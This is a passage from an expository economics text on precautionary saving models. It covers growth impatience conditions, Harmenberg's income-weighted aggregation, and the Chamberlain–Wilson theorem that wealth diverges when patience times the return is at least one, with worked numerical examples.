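Harmenberg turns this observation into a proof by following units of income instead of people. In his example, all households start with a permanent income of 1, which then rises by 50 percent for half of them and falls by 50 percent for the other half. The half that gained now receives three quarters of all income, so following income means giving the good shock a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. In general, if the shock has density f(ψ), the income-weighted density is ψf(ψ).

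For the saver with shocks of plus or minus 20 percent, the weights are 0.6 on 808 and 0.4 on 1,213. The weighted average is 970, the same as without shocks. The two figures always match because the average of 1/ψ under the new weights is E[ψ × 1/ψ], which equals 1. Strong growth impatience, restated for units of income, is therefore the same condition as growth impatience.

Harmenberg then shows that the income-weighted distribution of the ratio evolves by the same rules as the ordinary distribution, apart from the changed shock probabilities, so Szeidl's theorem also applies to it. A stable income-weighted distribution exists if log Þ is below the income-weighted expected value of log(Gψ). Growth impatience ensures this because the weighted expected value equals E[ψ log(Gψ)], which is at least log G by Jensen's inequality, since x log x is convex. At the baseline, the weighted expected value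 is 0.005 above log G, and the ordinary expected value is below log G by the same amount.

If we set aggregate income in year zero to 1, aggregate consumption in year t is Gᵗ times the income-weighted average of the consumption ratio c(m). Once the weighted distribution has settled, that average is constant, so aggregate consumption grows by the factor G each year. Aggregate wealth and market resources grow by the same factor for the same reason, so growth is balanced.

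Carroll had conjectured this result but looked for a different proof. Aggregate consumption relative to income equals the plain average of the savers' consumption ratios plus the covariance between those ratios and their incomes. Carroll suggested that one might show that this covariance shrinks to zero. Harmenberg found that the covariance is negative and does not shrink to zero. Its size equals the gap between the plain average and the income-weighted average. In the example with incomes of 1.5 and 0.5, if every household spends 1, the ratios are 0.67 and 2. Their plain average is 1.33, their income-weighted average is 1, and the covariance is −0.33.

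When growth impatience holds but Szeidl's condition fails, this gap appears to widen forever. Carroll and Shanker simulated 4 million such savers for 2,000 periods. In the second half of the simulation, the plain average of the consumption ratio grew at what looked like a constant rate, and the covariance became correspondingly more negative. They do not prove that these rates stay constant. Aggregate consumption still keeps pace with aggregate income, by Harmenberg's theorem.

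The aggregate ratio need not equal the individual pseudo-target. If every saver started at the pseudo-target, the economy would have balanced growth for one year. After that, their ratios would spread out, and because consumption is not proportional to resources, the spread would change total spending. Permanent incomes also spread out without limit, since each year's shocks add to the earlier ones. At the baseline, the standard deviation of log permanent income among people who started equal reaches 1 after a century. Models of actual populations usually include mortality to limit this spread, and that also loosens the growth impatience condition.

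### How patient a saver can be and still have a target

Solving the conditions for β shows how much patience each of them allows. Growth impatience requires (βR)^(1/γ) < G, or

β < G^γ/R

We replace G with G/E[1/ψ] for strong growth impatience, and with G times the geometric mean of ψ for Szeidl's condition. The table gives the resulting limits on β for a return of 4 percent, γ = 2 and permanent shocks of the baseline size.

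| Income growth | Growth impatience | Szeidl's condition | Strong growth impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.905 |
| 0 | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| 1% | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| 2% | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| 3% | 1.020 | 1.010 | 0.9999 |

With 3 percent income growth, every saver who discounts the future at all is growth impatient, and almost all of them have an individual wealth target. The limits tighten quickly as growth slows, and at 1 percent growth the baseline β of 0.96 only just satisfies strong growth impatience.

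With no growth, a saver with β = 0.96 satisfies only plain growth impatience. A typical saver's income then shrinks by half a percent a year, because the geometric mean of ψ is 0.995, while a rich saver's wealth shrinks by only 0.08 percent, so her ratio of wealth to income drifts upward. If we also remove the permanent shocks, all three conditions reduce to βR < 1, which requires β to be below about 0.962. The saver then has a target again, as in Carroll's simulations without growth.

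The first version of Carroll and Shanker's paper, which Carroll published alone in 2004, used a stricter condition from Deaton's work, βR E[(Gψ)^(−γ)] < 1. With 3 percent growth and γ = 2, it limits β to 0.990 instead of 0.9999. Carroll also cited estimates of how long people behave like buffer-stock savers. Gourinchas and Parker put this phase at ages 25 to about 40 or 45, while Cagetti, using the same model with different data, found that the median household saves towards a target into its fifties. Income growth usually slows in mid-career, which by itself would push people towards the limits in the table, though approaching retirement also gives them a reason to save more.

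The limits on β also depend on the interest rate, which in the baseline is only one percentage point above income growth. At 7 percent interest and 3 percent growth, growth impatience requires β below 0.991 and strong growth impatience requires β below 0.972.

Higher risk aversion raises the limit on β if income grows and lowers it if income shrinks. A higher γ brings Þ closer to 1, which makes it easier for Þ to stay below G when G is above 1 and harder when G is below 1. A saver with β = 0.995 and a return of 4 percent has a βR of 1.035. If her income grows by 3 percent a year and γ = 1.1, she wants her consumption to grow by 3.2 percent a year, so she is not growth impatient. She is growth impatient with γ = 2, when she wants growth of 1.7 percent, and with γ = 5, when she wants only 0.7 percent. As γ rises from 1.1 to 5, the limit on β rises from 0.993 to 1.115. If income instead falls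 by 2 percent a year, the limit drops from 0.923 at γ = 2 to 0.869 at γ = 5.

Raising γ raises the limit for growth impatience if G is above 1, but it raises the limit for strong growth impatience only if G is above E[1/ψ]. With baseline shocks, that requires growth of more than about 1 percent. If income grows by half a percent a year, raising γ from 2 to 5 raises the limit for growth impatience from 0.971 to 0.986 but lowers the limit for strong growth impatience from 0.952 to 0.938.

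The saver with β = 0.995 and γ = 2 has a strong growth impatience factor of 0.998, so she has an individual target even though βR is above 1. Her wealth still passes every fixed level in the long run, but her income grows just as fast. Without income growth, she would have no such target because Þ would be above G for any γ, and her wealth would outgrow her income.

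## Why wealth diverges when patience times the return exceeds one

If βR is above 1, the return on a saved unit more than makes up for a year's wait, so the saver has a reason to postpone some spending however rich she already is. Chamberlain and Wilson proved that her consumption and the resources that pay for it then grow without bound with probability one. The rate at which consumption must grow reconciles this result with growth impatience, under which a saver can have a target for her wealth relative to her income even though her βR is above 1.

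### What the theorem assumes

The saver lives forever and discounts the future by a constant β below 1. Her utility function is increasing and strictly concave, so more consumption always helps her, but each further unit helps less. It is also bounded, which means that it lies between zero and some finite maximum. For a constant return R, the result is that if βR > 1 and she is certain to receive some income at some date, then

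Cₜ → ∞ with probability one

Chamberlain and Wilson obtain this as a corollary of a theorem that also allows the return to fluctuate.

Carroll and Shanker's saver faces shocks with the same probabilities every year. Here, the saver's income can follow almost any pattern, as long as it is positive at least once. It may depend on her whole past, stop for decades or dwindle to nothing. Her borrowing limit may also vary with anything she knows, provided that if she ends one year at her limit, she can always meet the next year's limit by spending nothing.

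Easier credit does not prevent divergence either, though it lowers wealth along the way. Chamberlain and Wilson show that a saver with looser borrowing limits never holds more wealth, in any circumstances, than she would with tighter ones.

### Supermartingales

The proof relies on a fact about supermartingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value, given everything so far, is no higher than the current value. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1, and in each round it grows or shrinks by half with equal probability. After one round she has 1.5 or 0.5, which is 1 on average, so the game is fair and her stake is a supermartingale. It would also be a supermartingale if the odds were against her.

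The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. Treating the supermartingale as the price of a share shows why it can't swing back and forth forever. A trader buys one share whenever the price is 1 or less and sells it when the price reaches 2. Each completed trade earns her at least 1. If she is left with an unsold share, she loses at most the 1 she paid, because the price can't be negative. She can't expect to profit overall, because the price is never expected to rise. The expected number of completed trades is therefore at most one, and the price cannot cross from 1 to 2 infinitely often. The same reasoning works for any pair of levels.

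The sequence can't diverge to infinity either. If the gambler stops as soon as her stake reaches 100, her expected final stake is at most 1, so her chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 percent.

The limit may be far from the average. In the example, one gain and one loss together turn a stake of 1 into 0.75. Almost every gambler's stake therefore shrinks towards zero, although the average across all gamblers stays at 1.

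### From the value of wealth to consumption

Let V′ₜ be the marginal value of wealth, meaning the extra lifetime utility, as of period t, that the saver would get from one more unit of market resources. She could spend that unit now or save it until next period, so its value is at least as high as either use would give her:

V′ₜ ≥ u′(Cₜ)

V′ₜ ≥ βR Eₜ[V′ₜ₊₁]

Both inequalities hold even when she is at her borrowing limit, because the limit never stops her from spending or saving an additional unit.

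Now multiply the marginal value by (βR)ᵗ and call the product Zₜ. Multiplying the second inequality by (βR)ᵗ gives

Zₜ ≥ Eₜ[Zₜ₊₁]

So Z is a supermartingale. It is never negative, since more resources can't make her worse off, and by Doob's theorem it converges to a finite limit, which may differ from one life history to another.

The marginal value of wealth is Zₜ/(βR)ᵗ. When βR is above 1, the denominator grows without bound while the numerator converges, so the marginal value goes to zero. For example, suppose β = 0.99 and R = 1.10, so βR = 1.089, and Z converges to 50. The marginal value of wealth is then about 0.01 after 100 years and 0.000002 after 200.

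By the first inequality, the marginal utility of consumption must also go to zero. Unless the saver can be satiated, her marginal utility is positive at every finite level of consumption, so it can go to zero only if consumption eventually rises above any given level and stays there. Since we have redefined income so that she never borrows, her market resources are at least as large as her consumption, so they diverge too.

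Z must also start at a finite value. One more unit could be infinitely valuable to a saver with no resources, so Chamberlain and Wilson start the sequence at the first date on which she has some income.

If βR is 1, the multiplier stays at 1, and the argument shows only that the marginal value of wealth converges, not that it converges to zero. The outcome then depends on income risk. If βR is below 1, the multiplier shrinks and the argument doesn't establish whether the marginal value converges. For that case, *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (Stachurski and Toda, 2018) shows that rich savers spend more than the interest on their wealth, which brings their wealth back down. The proof requires relative risk aversion to stay bounded as consumption rises.

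Stachurski and Toda also explain why macroeconomists usually assume βR < 1. In a model economy without growth, if βR were above 1 for every household, their consumption would diverge and total demand would exceed what the economy could produce. The return has to be low enough to prevent this.

### Divergence without risk and with bounded utility

The proof doesn't depend on income risk. When βR is above 1, a saver whose income is constant and certain also accumulates wealth without bound, so her motive isn't precautionary.

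It may seem that bounded utility should stop her, since a rich saver has almost nothing left to gain. Consider the utility function u(C) = C/(1 + C), which is zero at zero consumption and never reaches 1. Its marginal utility is 1/(1 + C)². Without risk, and away from the borrowing limit, the Euler equation becomes

(1 + Cₜ₊₁)² = βR(1 + Cₜ)²

so 1 + C grows each year by the square root of βR, or 4.4 percent if βR is 1.089. Someone who consumes 99 already has 99 percent of the highest possible utility, and no increase in her consumption could add more than 0.01 to a year's utility. A century later she nevertheless consumes about 7,100.

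Both the benefit and the sacrifice of saving are tiny for her. Giving up one unit this year lowers her utility by about 0.0001. Next year she gets 1.1 units in return, each worth almost as much to her as the unit she gave up. The Euler equation depends on the ratio of marginal utilities in consecutive years, which can stay close to 1 even as both marginal utilities fall towards zero.

### Does the theorem cover CRRA utility?

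No CRRA function is bounded. If γ is 1 or more, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and if γ is 1 or less, it rises without limit as consumption grows. Taken literally, the theorem excludes the utility function economists use most.

Excluding unbounded utility matters less than it seems, because the supermartingale argument needs only an optimal plan with a finite value. Chamberlain and Wilson use boundedness to prove that an optimal plan exists, and again in the case where βR equals 1. Sotomayor (1984), in *On income fluctuations and capital gains*, had already allowed utility to be unbounded, but assumed that income is drawn independently from the same distribution each year. Chamberlain and Wilson, whose paper first circulated in the same year, extended some of these results to much more general income processes, but required utility to be bounded.

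Much of the later work on unbounded utility deals with savers whose βR is below 1. In *Solving the Income Fluctuation Problem with Unbounded Rewards*, Li and Stachurski find the optimal plan by repeatedly improving a guess, without requiring bounds on utility, assets, income or consumption. Each round reduces the error, measured in marginal utility, to at most βR times what it was, so the method relies on βR being below 1. In *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium in Bewley Economies*, Açıkgöz (2016) also assumes that households have βR below 1 and proves that their total savings grow without limit as the return rises towards 1/β. This agrees with the divergence theorem but describes what happens as βR approaches 1 from below.

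For γ above 1, Carroll and Shanker supply the missing piece. Their existence theorem requires a finite value of autarky and weak return impatience, but it does not require βR to be below 1. Their saver always consumes something and never spends everything, so her Euler equation holds exactly, and we can run the argument with marginal utility in place of the marginal value of wealth:

Zₜ = (βR)ᵗCₜ^(−γ)

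Since (βR)ᵗ equals Þ^(γt), raising both sides to the power −1/γ gives

Zₜ^(−1/γ) = Cₜ/Þᵗ

Z converges to a finite limit. With CRRA utility, Cₜ/Þᵗ converges to a positive number if that limit is positive and goes to infinity if it is zero. Consumption therefore diverges, and in the long run it grows at least as fast as Þᵗ, the path it would follow without risk.

Like the gambler's fortune, Z has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. With γ = 2, Z reaches that level only if consumption falls to a tenth of C₀Þᵗ. If βR is 1.089, C₀Þᵗ is 71 times initial consumption after a century. The saver therefore has at least a 99 percent chance that her consumption never falls below seven times its initial level from the hundredth year on. This holds however risky her income is, although a riskier income may make her start from a lower level of consumption.

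When γ is below 1, an optimal plan may not exist, and then the theorem cannot apply. The saver with β = 0.99, γ = 0.5 and a 4 percent return has a βR of 1.03 but no optimal plan, because she always gains by waiting another year to spend. If a saver with γ below 1 and βR above 1 is return impatient and has bounded income, she has an optimal plan, and the same argument shows that her consumption diverges.

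### Diverging levels and bounded ratios

With βR above 1, consumption must eventually grow at least as fast as Þᵗ. Growth impatience means income grows faster than Þᵗ. If both conditions hold, a saver's consumption and resources can keep pace with her income. They eventually exceed every fixed level, as the theorem requires, while their ratio to income stays near a target.

We can also apply the supermartingale argument to the ratio itself. With CRRA utility, the utility of spending C = cP is P^(1−γ) times the utility of c. Dividing everything by permanent income therefore produces a new saving problem in which average income is constant. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (2020) uses this step to reduce a problem with wealth and income to one with only their ratio, and Carroll and Shanker use it too. Without permanent shocks, the return in the new problem is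 R/G and the discount factor is βG^(1−γ). Their product is

βG^(1−γ) × R/G = βR/G^γ = (Þ/G)^γ

Growth impatience is thus the condition that patience times the return is below 1 in the problem for the ratio. When Þ is above G, this product is above 1, and the ratio diverges for the same reason that the level diverges when βR is above 1. (The new discount factor must itself be below 1, which is the finite value of autarky condition without permanent shocks.)

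Two savers who differ only in their return show both outcomes. Each has β = 0.99, γ = 2 and income growth of 3 percent, with no permanent shocks.

| | 5 percent return | 10 percent return |
|---|---|---|
| βR | 1.040 | 1.089 |
| Þ | 1.020 | 1.044 |
| Þ/G | 0.990 | 1.013 |
| Level of resources | Diverges | Diverges |
| Ratio to income | Has a target | Diverges |

Suppose both start with 1,000 times their annual income, so wages hardly matter at first. The saver with the 5 percent return lets her resources grow by 2 percent a year, more slowly than her income. After a century she has six or seven times as much money as she started with, but her ratio has fallen to about a third of its initial value. It keeps falling until it nears the target, after which her resources grow by about 3 percent a year on average, in line with her income.

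The saver with the 10 percent return lets her resources grow by 4.4 percent a year. Her ratio rises by about 1.3 percent a year and reaches roughly 3,700 after a century.

She doesn't need to start out wealthy. Suppose she faces no income risk and begins with one year's income of 100 and no other wealth. Her human wealth, including this year's income, is 1,571. She spends 5.1 percent of that, or 81, and saves the remaining 19 of this year's income. Her total wealth, including future wages, then grows by 4.4 percent a year. Her market resources are 43 times her annual income after a century and 200 times after two centuries.

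If the saver with the 5 percent return faces no risk and starts with no wealth, she spends her whole income every year and would borrow if she could. Her consumption and market resources still grow without bound because her income does, even though she never saves. Market resources can therefore grow without bound without any savings when income grows, but not when income is bounded. With income risk, the growth-impatient saver holds a buffer roughly proportional to her income, so her savings also grow without bound.

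The level diverges while the ratio has a target whenever

1 < βR < G^γ

For these savers, this means any return between about 1.0 and 7.2 percent. With γ = 5, the upper end rises to 17 percent. Without income growth, G^γ is 1 and the range disappears.

With permanent shocks of the baseline size, the saver with the 5 percent return barely keeps her individual target because her strong growth impatience factor is 0.9998, just below one. Much larger shocks can make even her ratio of resources to income diverge. Szeidl's condition fails if log Þ exceeds E[log(Gψ)]. Consumption growing at least as fast as Þᵗ must then outgrow her income with probability one, so the ratio diverges too.

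## The borderline case where patience times the return equals one

When βR is exactly 1, the return on savings exactly offsets the saver's impatience, so without risk she wants to consume the same amount every year. The supermartingale argument establishes that her marginal value of wealth converges but doesn't determine the limit, which depends on her income. If she knows her future income and its present value is bounded, her consumption settles at a finite level. If her income stays uncertain enough forever, her consumption and wealth grow without bound, but extremely slowly.

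### No discounting and no interest

Economists first studied the simplest version of this case, in which β and R are both 1. The saver values every year equally and earns no interest on her savings. Her income each year is an independent draw from a fixed distribution with mean μ.

Her total utility could be infinite over an infinite life, so Yaari (1976), in *A law of large numbers in the theory of consumer's choice under uncertainty*, gave her a life of T years and let T grow. She could borrow at zero interest as long as she stayed solvent over her whole life. As T grows, her consumption in any given year approaches μ with probability one. Good and bad years nearly cancel over a long life, so she can spend her average income and let her savings or debts absorb the difference. Her wealth then changes each year by the gap between her income and μ, so it follows a random walk without drift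 and swings ever more widely above and below zero.

Jack Schechtman asked what happens if she can't borrow, first in his Berkeley thesis, *Some Applications of Competitive Prices to Dynamic Programming Problems Under Uncertainty* (1973), and then in *An income fluctuation problem* (1976). The thesis shows that she always spends less than μ, however rich she is. This rules out the natural guess that she spends μ whenever she has that much and everything she has otherwise.

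The proof compares her with someone who starts with nothing. Let h(M) be the extra lifetime utility that she gets from starting with resources M, in the limit of a very long life. Schechtman shows that h is strictly concave and satisfies

h(M) + u(μ) = u(c(M)) + E[h(M − c(M) + Y)]

If she spent exactly μ at some M, the two utility terms would cancel, leaving h(M) = E[h(M − μ + Y)]. But M − μ + Y is a gamble with mean M, and h is strictly concave, so the right side must be less than h(M). She therefore never spends exactly μ. Since her spending starts at zero and changes continuously with M, it stays below μ and approaches it as M goes to infinity.

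Her wealth goes to infinity with probability one. Her marginal utility converges by the supermartingale argument. Because marginal utility is a continuous, strictly decreasing function of her resources, her resources must either converge to a finite number or go to infinity. They can't converge to a finite number because each new income draw moves them.

We can estimate how much she saves when she is rich. Let g(M) be the amount by which her spending falls short of μ. When g is small, marginal utility is approximately linear in it, so g(M) must equal its own expected value next year. Her resources change by g plus a random income deviation with variance σ², and expanding to second order gives

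g g′ + ½σ²g″ = 0

The solution that matches Schechtman's limit is g = σ²/M. If the standard deviation σ is 0.1, a saver with resources of 10 saves only 0.001 a year on average. Without this small upward drift, her wealth would run out repeatedly. Her expected squared wealth rises by 3σ² a year, so her wealth is typically about 17 after 10,000 years and 170 after a million.

Her wealth diverges, but her consumption only approaches μ. At zero interest, even a large fortune spread over an infinite life adds almost nothing to each year's spending.

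In *The permanent income hypothesis* (1977), Truman Bewley kept the ban on borrowing but allowed discounting and let income and the utility function vary randomly, with probabilities that stay the same over time. Marginal utility approaches a constant as the horizon and the date go to infinity and β goes to 1, so in the limit income risk no longer affects the saver. Chamberlain and Wilson point out that with a fixed β below 1 and a positive interest rate, the only counterpart to these results is that marginal utility converges to zero.

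### When the saver knows her future income

Now let R be above 1 and β equal to 1/R. If the saver knows all her future income, her consumption never falls from one year to the next. If it did, she could gain by saving more in the earlier year and spending more in the later one. Her consumption can rise only after a year in which she spent everything and would have liked to borrow.

To find where it ends up, suppose she starts year t without savings. The highest constant consumption that her income from then on can pay for is

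sₜ = ((R − 1)/R)(Yₜ + Yₜ₊₁/R + Yₜ₊₂/R² + …)

if we ignore the borrowing limit in the years soon after t. Chamberlain and Wilson prove that her consumption converges to the highest of these levels over all starting years or, if there is no highest one, to the level that they approach. It is finite unless the present value of future income is unbounded.

Three savers with a return of 4 percent and no initial savings illustrate the result.

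| Known income | Consumption | Savings at the start of a year, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for ten years, then 1 | 1.162 every year | 4.2 |
| 1 for ten years, then 1.5 | 1 for ten years, then 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.1 and 0.9 in alternate years | 1.002 every year | 0 or 0.10 |

The saver whose income falls builds up savings for ten years and then lives on her wage and the interest. The saver whose income alternates never needs savings of more than about a tenth of a year's income.

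A tighter borrowing limit can raise consumption in the long run. If the saver with rising income could borrow freely, she would spend 1.338 every year and pay interest forever on the debt from her first decade. Because she can't borrow, she eventually spends 1.5. She is still worse off, because she would value the extra spending in the first ten years more than the later spending she would give up to repay it.

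### How uncertain income must be

The outcome changes if a coin toss decides each year whether income is 1.1 or 0.9. Average income is the same as for the saver with alternating income, but wealth now grows without bound. Chamberlain and Wilson prove this for any income process that stays uncertain enough. Let Hₜ be the present value of income from year t on:

Hₜ = Yₜ + Yₜ₊₁/R + Yₜ₊₂/R² + …

Their condition is that there is some ε > 0 such that, for every number α, every date t and everything the saver may have learned by then,

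P(α ≤ Hₜ ≤ α + ε | information at t) < 1 − ε

The condition means that she can never be nearly sure of the present value of her income. There must be a single ε > 0 such that, at every date and after any history, the present value falls outside any given interval of width ε with probability greater than ε. If income has an upper limit, it is enough that the variance of Hₜ, given what she knows, always stays above some fixed positive number.

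The coin toss meets the condition. Next year's toss changes the present value by 0.2/1.04, or 0.192, regardless of the later tosses. An interval of width 0.19 therefore can't contain the present value under both heads and tails, so the present value falls inside it with probability at most one half. That is less than 1 − 0.19, so ε = 0.19 works.

A saver with random wages for forty years and a fixed pension forever after does not meet the condition, because her uncertainty ends. Once her pension starts, she is in the same position as a saver with certain income, and her consumption settles at a finite level that depends on how her wages turned out.

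If βR = 1 and the condition holds, consumption goes to infinity with probability one, and so do her resources.

### Why consumption can't settle

When income draws are independent, Schechtman's argument is almost enough. Marginal utility converges, so resources must either converge or grow without bound, and new income draws keep them from converging. The same argument works for a CRRA saver who has an optimal plan and faces no permanent shocks. With more general income processes, however, the saver's spending may depend on her whole past as well as on her resources, so steady consumption doesn't imply steady resources. Chamberlain and Wilson therefore argue from the budget constraint instead.

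Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that consumption settles at a finite level with positive probability. We can then choose a narrow band from b to b + δ and a date τ at which, given what some saver knows, her consumption will stay in the band forever with probability above 1 − ε. Such a date exists because, as information accumulates, it becomes almost certain where a converging sequence will end up.

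If her consumption stays in the band from τ on, its present value is between bR/(R − 1) and (b + δ)R/(R − 1). She pays for it with her known resources at τ and her later income, which is still uncertain at τ.

If her income turns out to be worth more than she needs, the surplus earns interest and grows without limit. At 4 percent interest, a surplus worth 0.1 at τ grows to 5 after a century and 255 after two. Chamberlain and Wilson show that an optimal saver's consumption exceeds any given level once her wealth is large enough, so she would leave the band. If her income is worth less than she needs, she runs out of money and must also leave the band.

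To stay in the band forever, she therefore needs later income whose present value lies between bR/(R − 1) − M_τ and (b + δ)R/(R − 1) − M_τ. This interval has width δR/(R − 1), which is 26δ at 4 percent interest, and we can make it smaller than ε by choosing a narrow enough band. Given what she knows at τ, the present value of her income would then lie in an interval narrower than ε with probability above 1 − ε. The uncertainty condition rules this out, so consumption can't settle at any finite level and must go to infinity.

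The lecture notes *Self Insurance and Risk Taking* (Angeletos, 2004) show with a shorter argument that wealth can't have a ceiling when income draws are independent. Suppose the saver's resources could never exceed some maximum. At the maximum, they could only stay the same or fall, and with random income they would sometimes fall. The expected marginal value of wealth next year would then be higher than the marginal value now. But when βR is 1, an optimal saver's marginal value is never below its expected value next year. The argument rules out a fixed ceiling, but wealth might still keep coming back down. Proving that wealth diverges also requires showing that marginal utility converges.

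### Is risk aversion the explanation?

Chamberlain and Wilson call it a bit misleading to explain the result by saying that people who dislike risk save more when their income is uncertain. This gives a reason for higher average wealth, but not for consumption that exceeds every level. Over a finite life, uncertainty may not even raise saving.

One counterexample is a saver with quadratic utility who lives for T years. Each year her income is last year's income times an independent random factor with mean 1. Since βR is 1 and her marginal utility is linear, she wants to keep her expected consumption level. Her expected income is already level, so her best plan is to spend exactly what she earns. More income risk doesn't change this plan, and her expected consumption never rises above her initial income.

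The example shows that risk aversion need not raise saving, but it isn't a finite-horizon version of the theorem, because the uncertainty condition would fail if this income process continued forever. Income could fall so close to zero that the present value of all later income would almost certainly be tiny, and the saver would then be nearly sure of that value.

For consumption to grow, however, the utility function must have some curvature. If utility is linear over a wide enough range, income is bounded, and βR is 1, a unit of income gives the same discounted utility whenever the saver spends it. Spending each year's income in the year she receives it is then as good as any other plan, so her consumption need not grow. Chamberlain and Wilson found no explanation of the result that avoids the convergence theorem for supermartingales.

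The borrowing limit is part of the reason why wealth rises. Violante, in the textbook chapter *Consumption*, shows that when a saver has quadratic utility, independent income draws and no borrowing limit, her wealth is a random walk without drift. Sooner or later, she would need more debt than any fixed limit allows. Krueger (2025), in *An Introduction to Macroeconomics with Household Heterogeneity*, adds a ban on borrowing and obtains

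Cₜ = min(Mₜ, Eₜ[Cₜ₊₁])

A saver whose marginal utility is a straight line can still save as a precaution. If bad luck next year might force her to cut her spending, her expected consumption next year is lower, so she spends less now. Schechtman's rich saver, at zero interest, also saves because she might one day run out of money, so the estimate σ²/M for her contains no utility parameter.

A saver with βR equal to 1 may run out of money before she becomes rich. Chamberlain and Wilson prove that if the marginal utility of living on current income alone is bounded above, she has a positive probability of hitting her borrowing limit at least once. If she never hit it, her marginal value of wealth would have the same positive expected value every year. But her marginal value of wealth is bounded and goes to zero with probability one, so its expected value would also have to go to zero, which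 is a contradiction. She hits the limit only a finite number of times because her wealth eventually diverges. The CRRA saver who might earn nothing next year is an exception, because she never spends everything.

### How slow the divergence is

The theorem doesn't say how long divergence takes, but we can estimate it for a rich CRRA saver with independent income shocks. Let Δ be the change in her consumption from this year to the next, with variance v. With βR equal to 1, the Euler equation is

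C^(−γ) = E[(C + Δ)^(−γ)]

Expanding the right side to second order and solving for the expected change gives

E[Δ] ≈ (γ + 1)v/(2C)

Her expected squared consumption therefore rises by

2C E[Δ] + v ≈ (γ + 2)v

each year. Angeletos obtains γ in place of γ + 1 in the expected change, because he adapts a formula for a different utility function. Expanding the CRRA Euler equation directly gives γ + 1.

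The variance v is small because a rich saver spreads each shock over all future years. She spends a share 1 − 1/R of a temporary gain, or 3.85 percent at 4 percent interest. If her income has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, her consumption typically changes by 0.00385 a year, so v is 0.0000148. With γ = 2, expected squared consumption rises by 0.000059 a year. At that rate, consumption takes about 50,000 years to double from 1 to 2, because its square must rise by 3.

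With a βR of only 1.01, consumption without risk grows by 0.5 percent a year instead of staying constant, and doubles in about 140 years. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the estimate.

| Case | Years for consumption to double |
|---|---|
| βR = 1, γ = 2, 4 percent return, income deviation 0.1 | 50,700 |
| γ = 10 | 16,900 |
| 10 percent return, with β lowered to keep βR at 1 | 9,100 |
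| Income deviation 0.3 | 5,600 |
| βR = 1.01, ignoring risk | 140 |

These figures are rough because the approximation requires more wealth than a saver has when she consumes about as much as she earns. Near the borrowing limit, she spends more of each shock and has a stronger reason to save, so her consumption should grow faster at first than estimated. Later growth is slow in any case. If she already has 13 years' income in savings and consumes 1.5, reaching 2 still takes about 30,000 years.

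Over a century, expected consumption rises by about 0.2 percent, while random changes typically move it by 4 percent in either direction, so the upward drift is too small to notice in a human lifetime. Consumption can also fall a lot, but the chance that it ever falls to half its present level is at most 25 percent. This follows from the same reasoning as for the gambler's stake, because with γ = 2, halving consumption quadruples marginal utility.

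The squared-consumption rule also suggests why such a weak drift is enough. A random walker's expected squared distance from the origin rises at each step by the number of dimensions times the variance in each direction. With γ = 2, consumption behaves like the distance of a random walker in four dimensions. Schechtman's saver, whose expected squared wealth rises by 3σ² a year, corresponds to three dimensions. A random walker in one or two dimensions keeps coming back near the origin, but in three or more she eventually leaves any given neighbourhood of it for good.

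This behaviour depends on βR being almost exactly 1. For other values near 1, the expected growth rate of consumption is approximately

log(βR)/γ + (γ + 1)v/(2C²)

For the saver who consumes 1, the risk term is 0.000022. Impatience outweighs it even when βR is 0.99995, and at the baseline value of 0.9984 the downward pull of impatience is about 36 times as strong. The risk term also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of consumption, so with CRRA utility and independent shocks, any fixed βR below 1 eventually stops the growth. With other utility functions, the risk term can shrink more slowly, and Chamberlain and Wilson cite an example by Schechtman and Escudero in which consumption diverges even though βR is below 1.

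## Caution that does not fade with wealth

With CRRA and many other utility functions, βR below 1 is enough to keep a saver's wealth bounded if her income is bounded too. It may not be enough if a rich saver minds a given income risk as much as a poor one does, or if she values wealth for its own sake.

### The usual argument for a ceiling

Consider a saver who lives on her wealth and will never earn income again. With βR below 1, her consumption falls from one year to the next, and how far it falls depends on her relative risk aversion. For a general utility function this is −Cu″(C)/u′(C), roughly the percentage by which marginal utility drops when consumption rises by 1 percent. If it is never above some number γ̄, her consumption next year is at most θ times this year's, where

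θ = (βR)^(1/γ̄)

Such a plan costs at most C/(1 − θ/R), so she spends at least the share 1 − θ/R of her wealth each year. This is more than the sustainable share, 1 − 1/R, and each year her wealth falls to at most θ times its previous level.

Now give her a risky income. Stachurski and Toda prove that, at any level of resources, she spends at least as much as the saver without income. Her income may be very uncertain, but it is never negative, so she has no reason to save more than someone who will earn nothing at all. Her resources therefore satisfy

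Mₜ₊₁ ≤ θMₜ + Yₜ₊₁

Her wealth shrinks in proportion to its size, while her income has a fixed maximum, Ȳ. Above some level of wealth, even the maximum income can't make up for the shrinkage. If she starts below Ȳ/(1 − θ), she never rises above it.

This ceiling can be very high. It is about 1,900 when β = 0.96, the return is 4 percent, γ = 2 and income never exceeds 1.5. With a 2 percent return instead, it is about 140. Most savers would start drawing down their wealth long before reaching it, because the calculation leaves out what they spend from their wages.

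The argument also works if γ̄ limits relative risk aversion only at high consumption, because it depends only on how rich savers behave. Stachurski and Toda extend it to incomes with no maximum. Wealth then has no maximum either, but its distribution can't have a thicker tail than income's. *Corrigendum to “An impossibility theorem for wealth in heterogeneous-agent models”* corrects their proof that rich savers spend at least a fixed share of their wealth.

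### Schechtman and Escudero's counterexample

Schechtman and Escudero (1977), in *Some results on “an income fluctuation problem”*, gave an example in which the saver's resources go to infinity with probability one even though βR is below 1. The return is safe and, as Chamberlain and Wilson note, income is independent from year to year. Açıkgöz cites the example to show what can happen under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) when earnings are random enough.

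Absolute risk aversion is −u″(C)/u′(C), which is relative risk aversion divided by consumption. Under CARA it is a fixed number A, and

u(C) = −exp(−AC)/A

so marginal utility is exp(−AC). Relative risk aversion is AC, which grows without limit as the saver gets richer, so no γ̄ exists and the argument for a ceiling fails.

If average income is 1, a saver with A = 4 would give up 0.33 to avoid an even chance of consuming 0.5 more or 0.5 less, whether she normally consumes 1 or 1,000. To avoid the same gamble, a CRRA saver with γ = 4 would give up 0.38 if she consumes 1, but only 0.05 if she consumes 10 and 0.0005 if she consumes 1,000.

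### How fast the CARA saver gets richer

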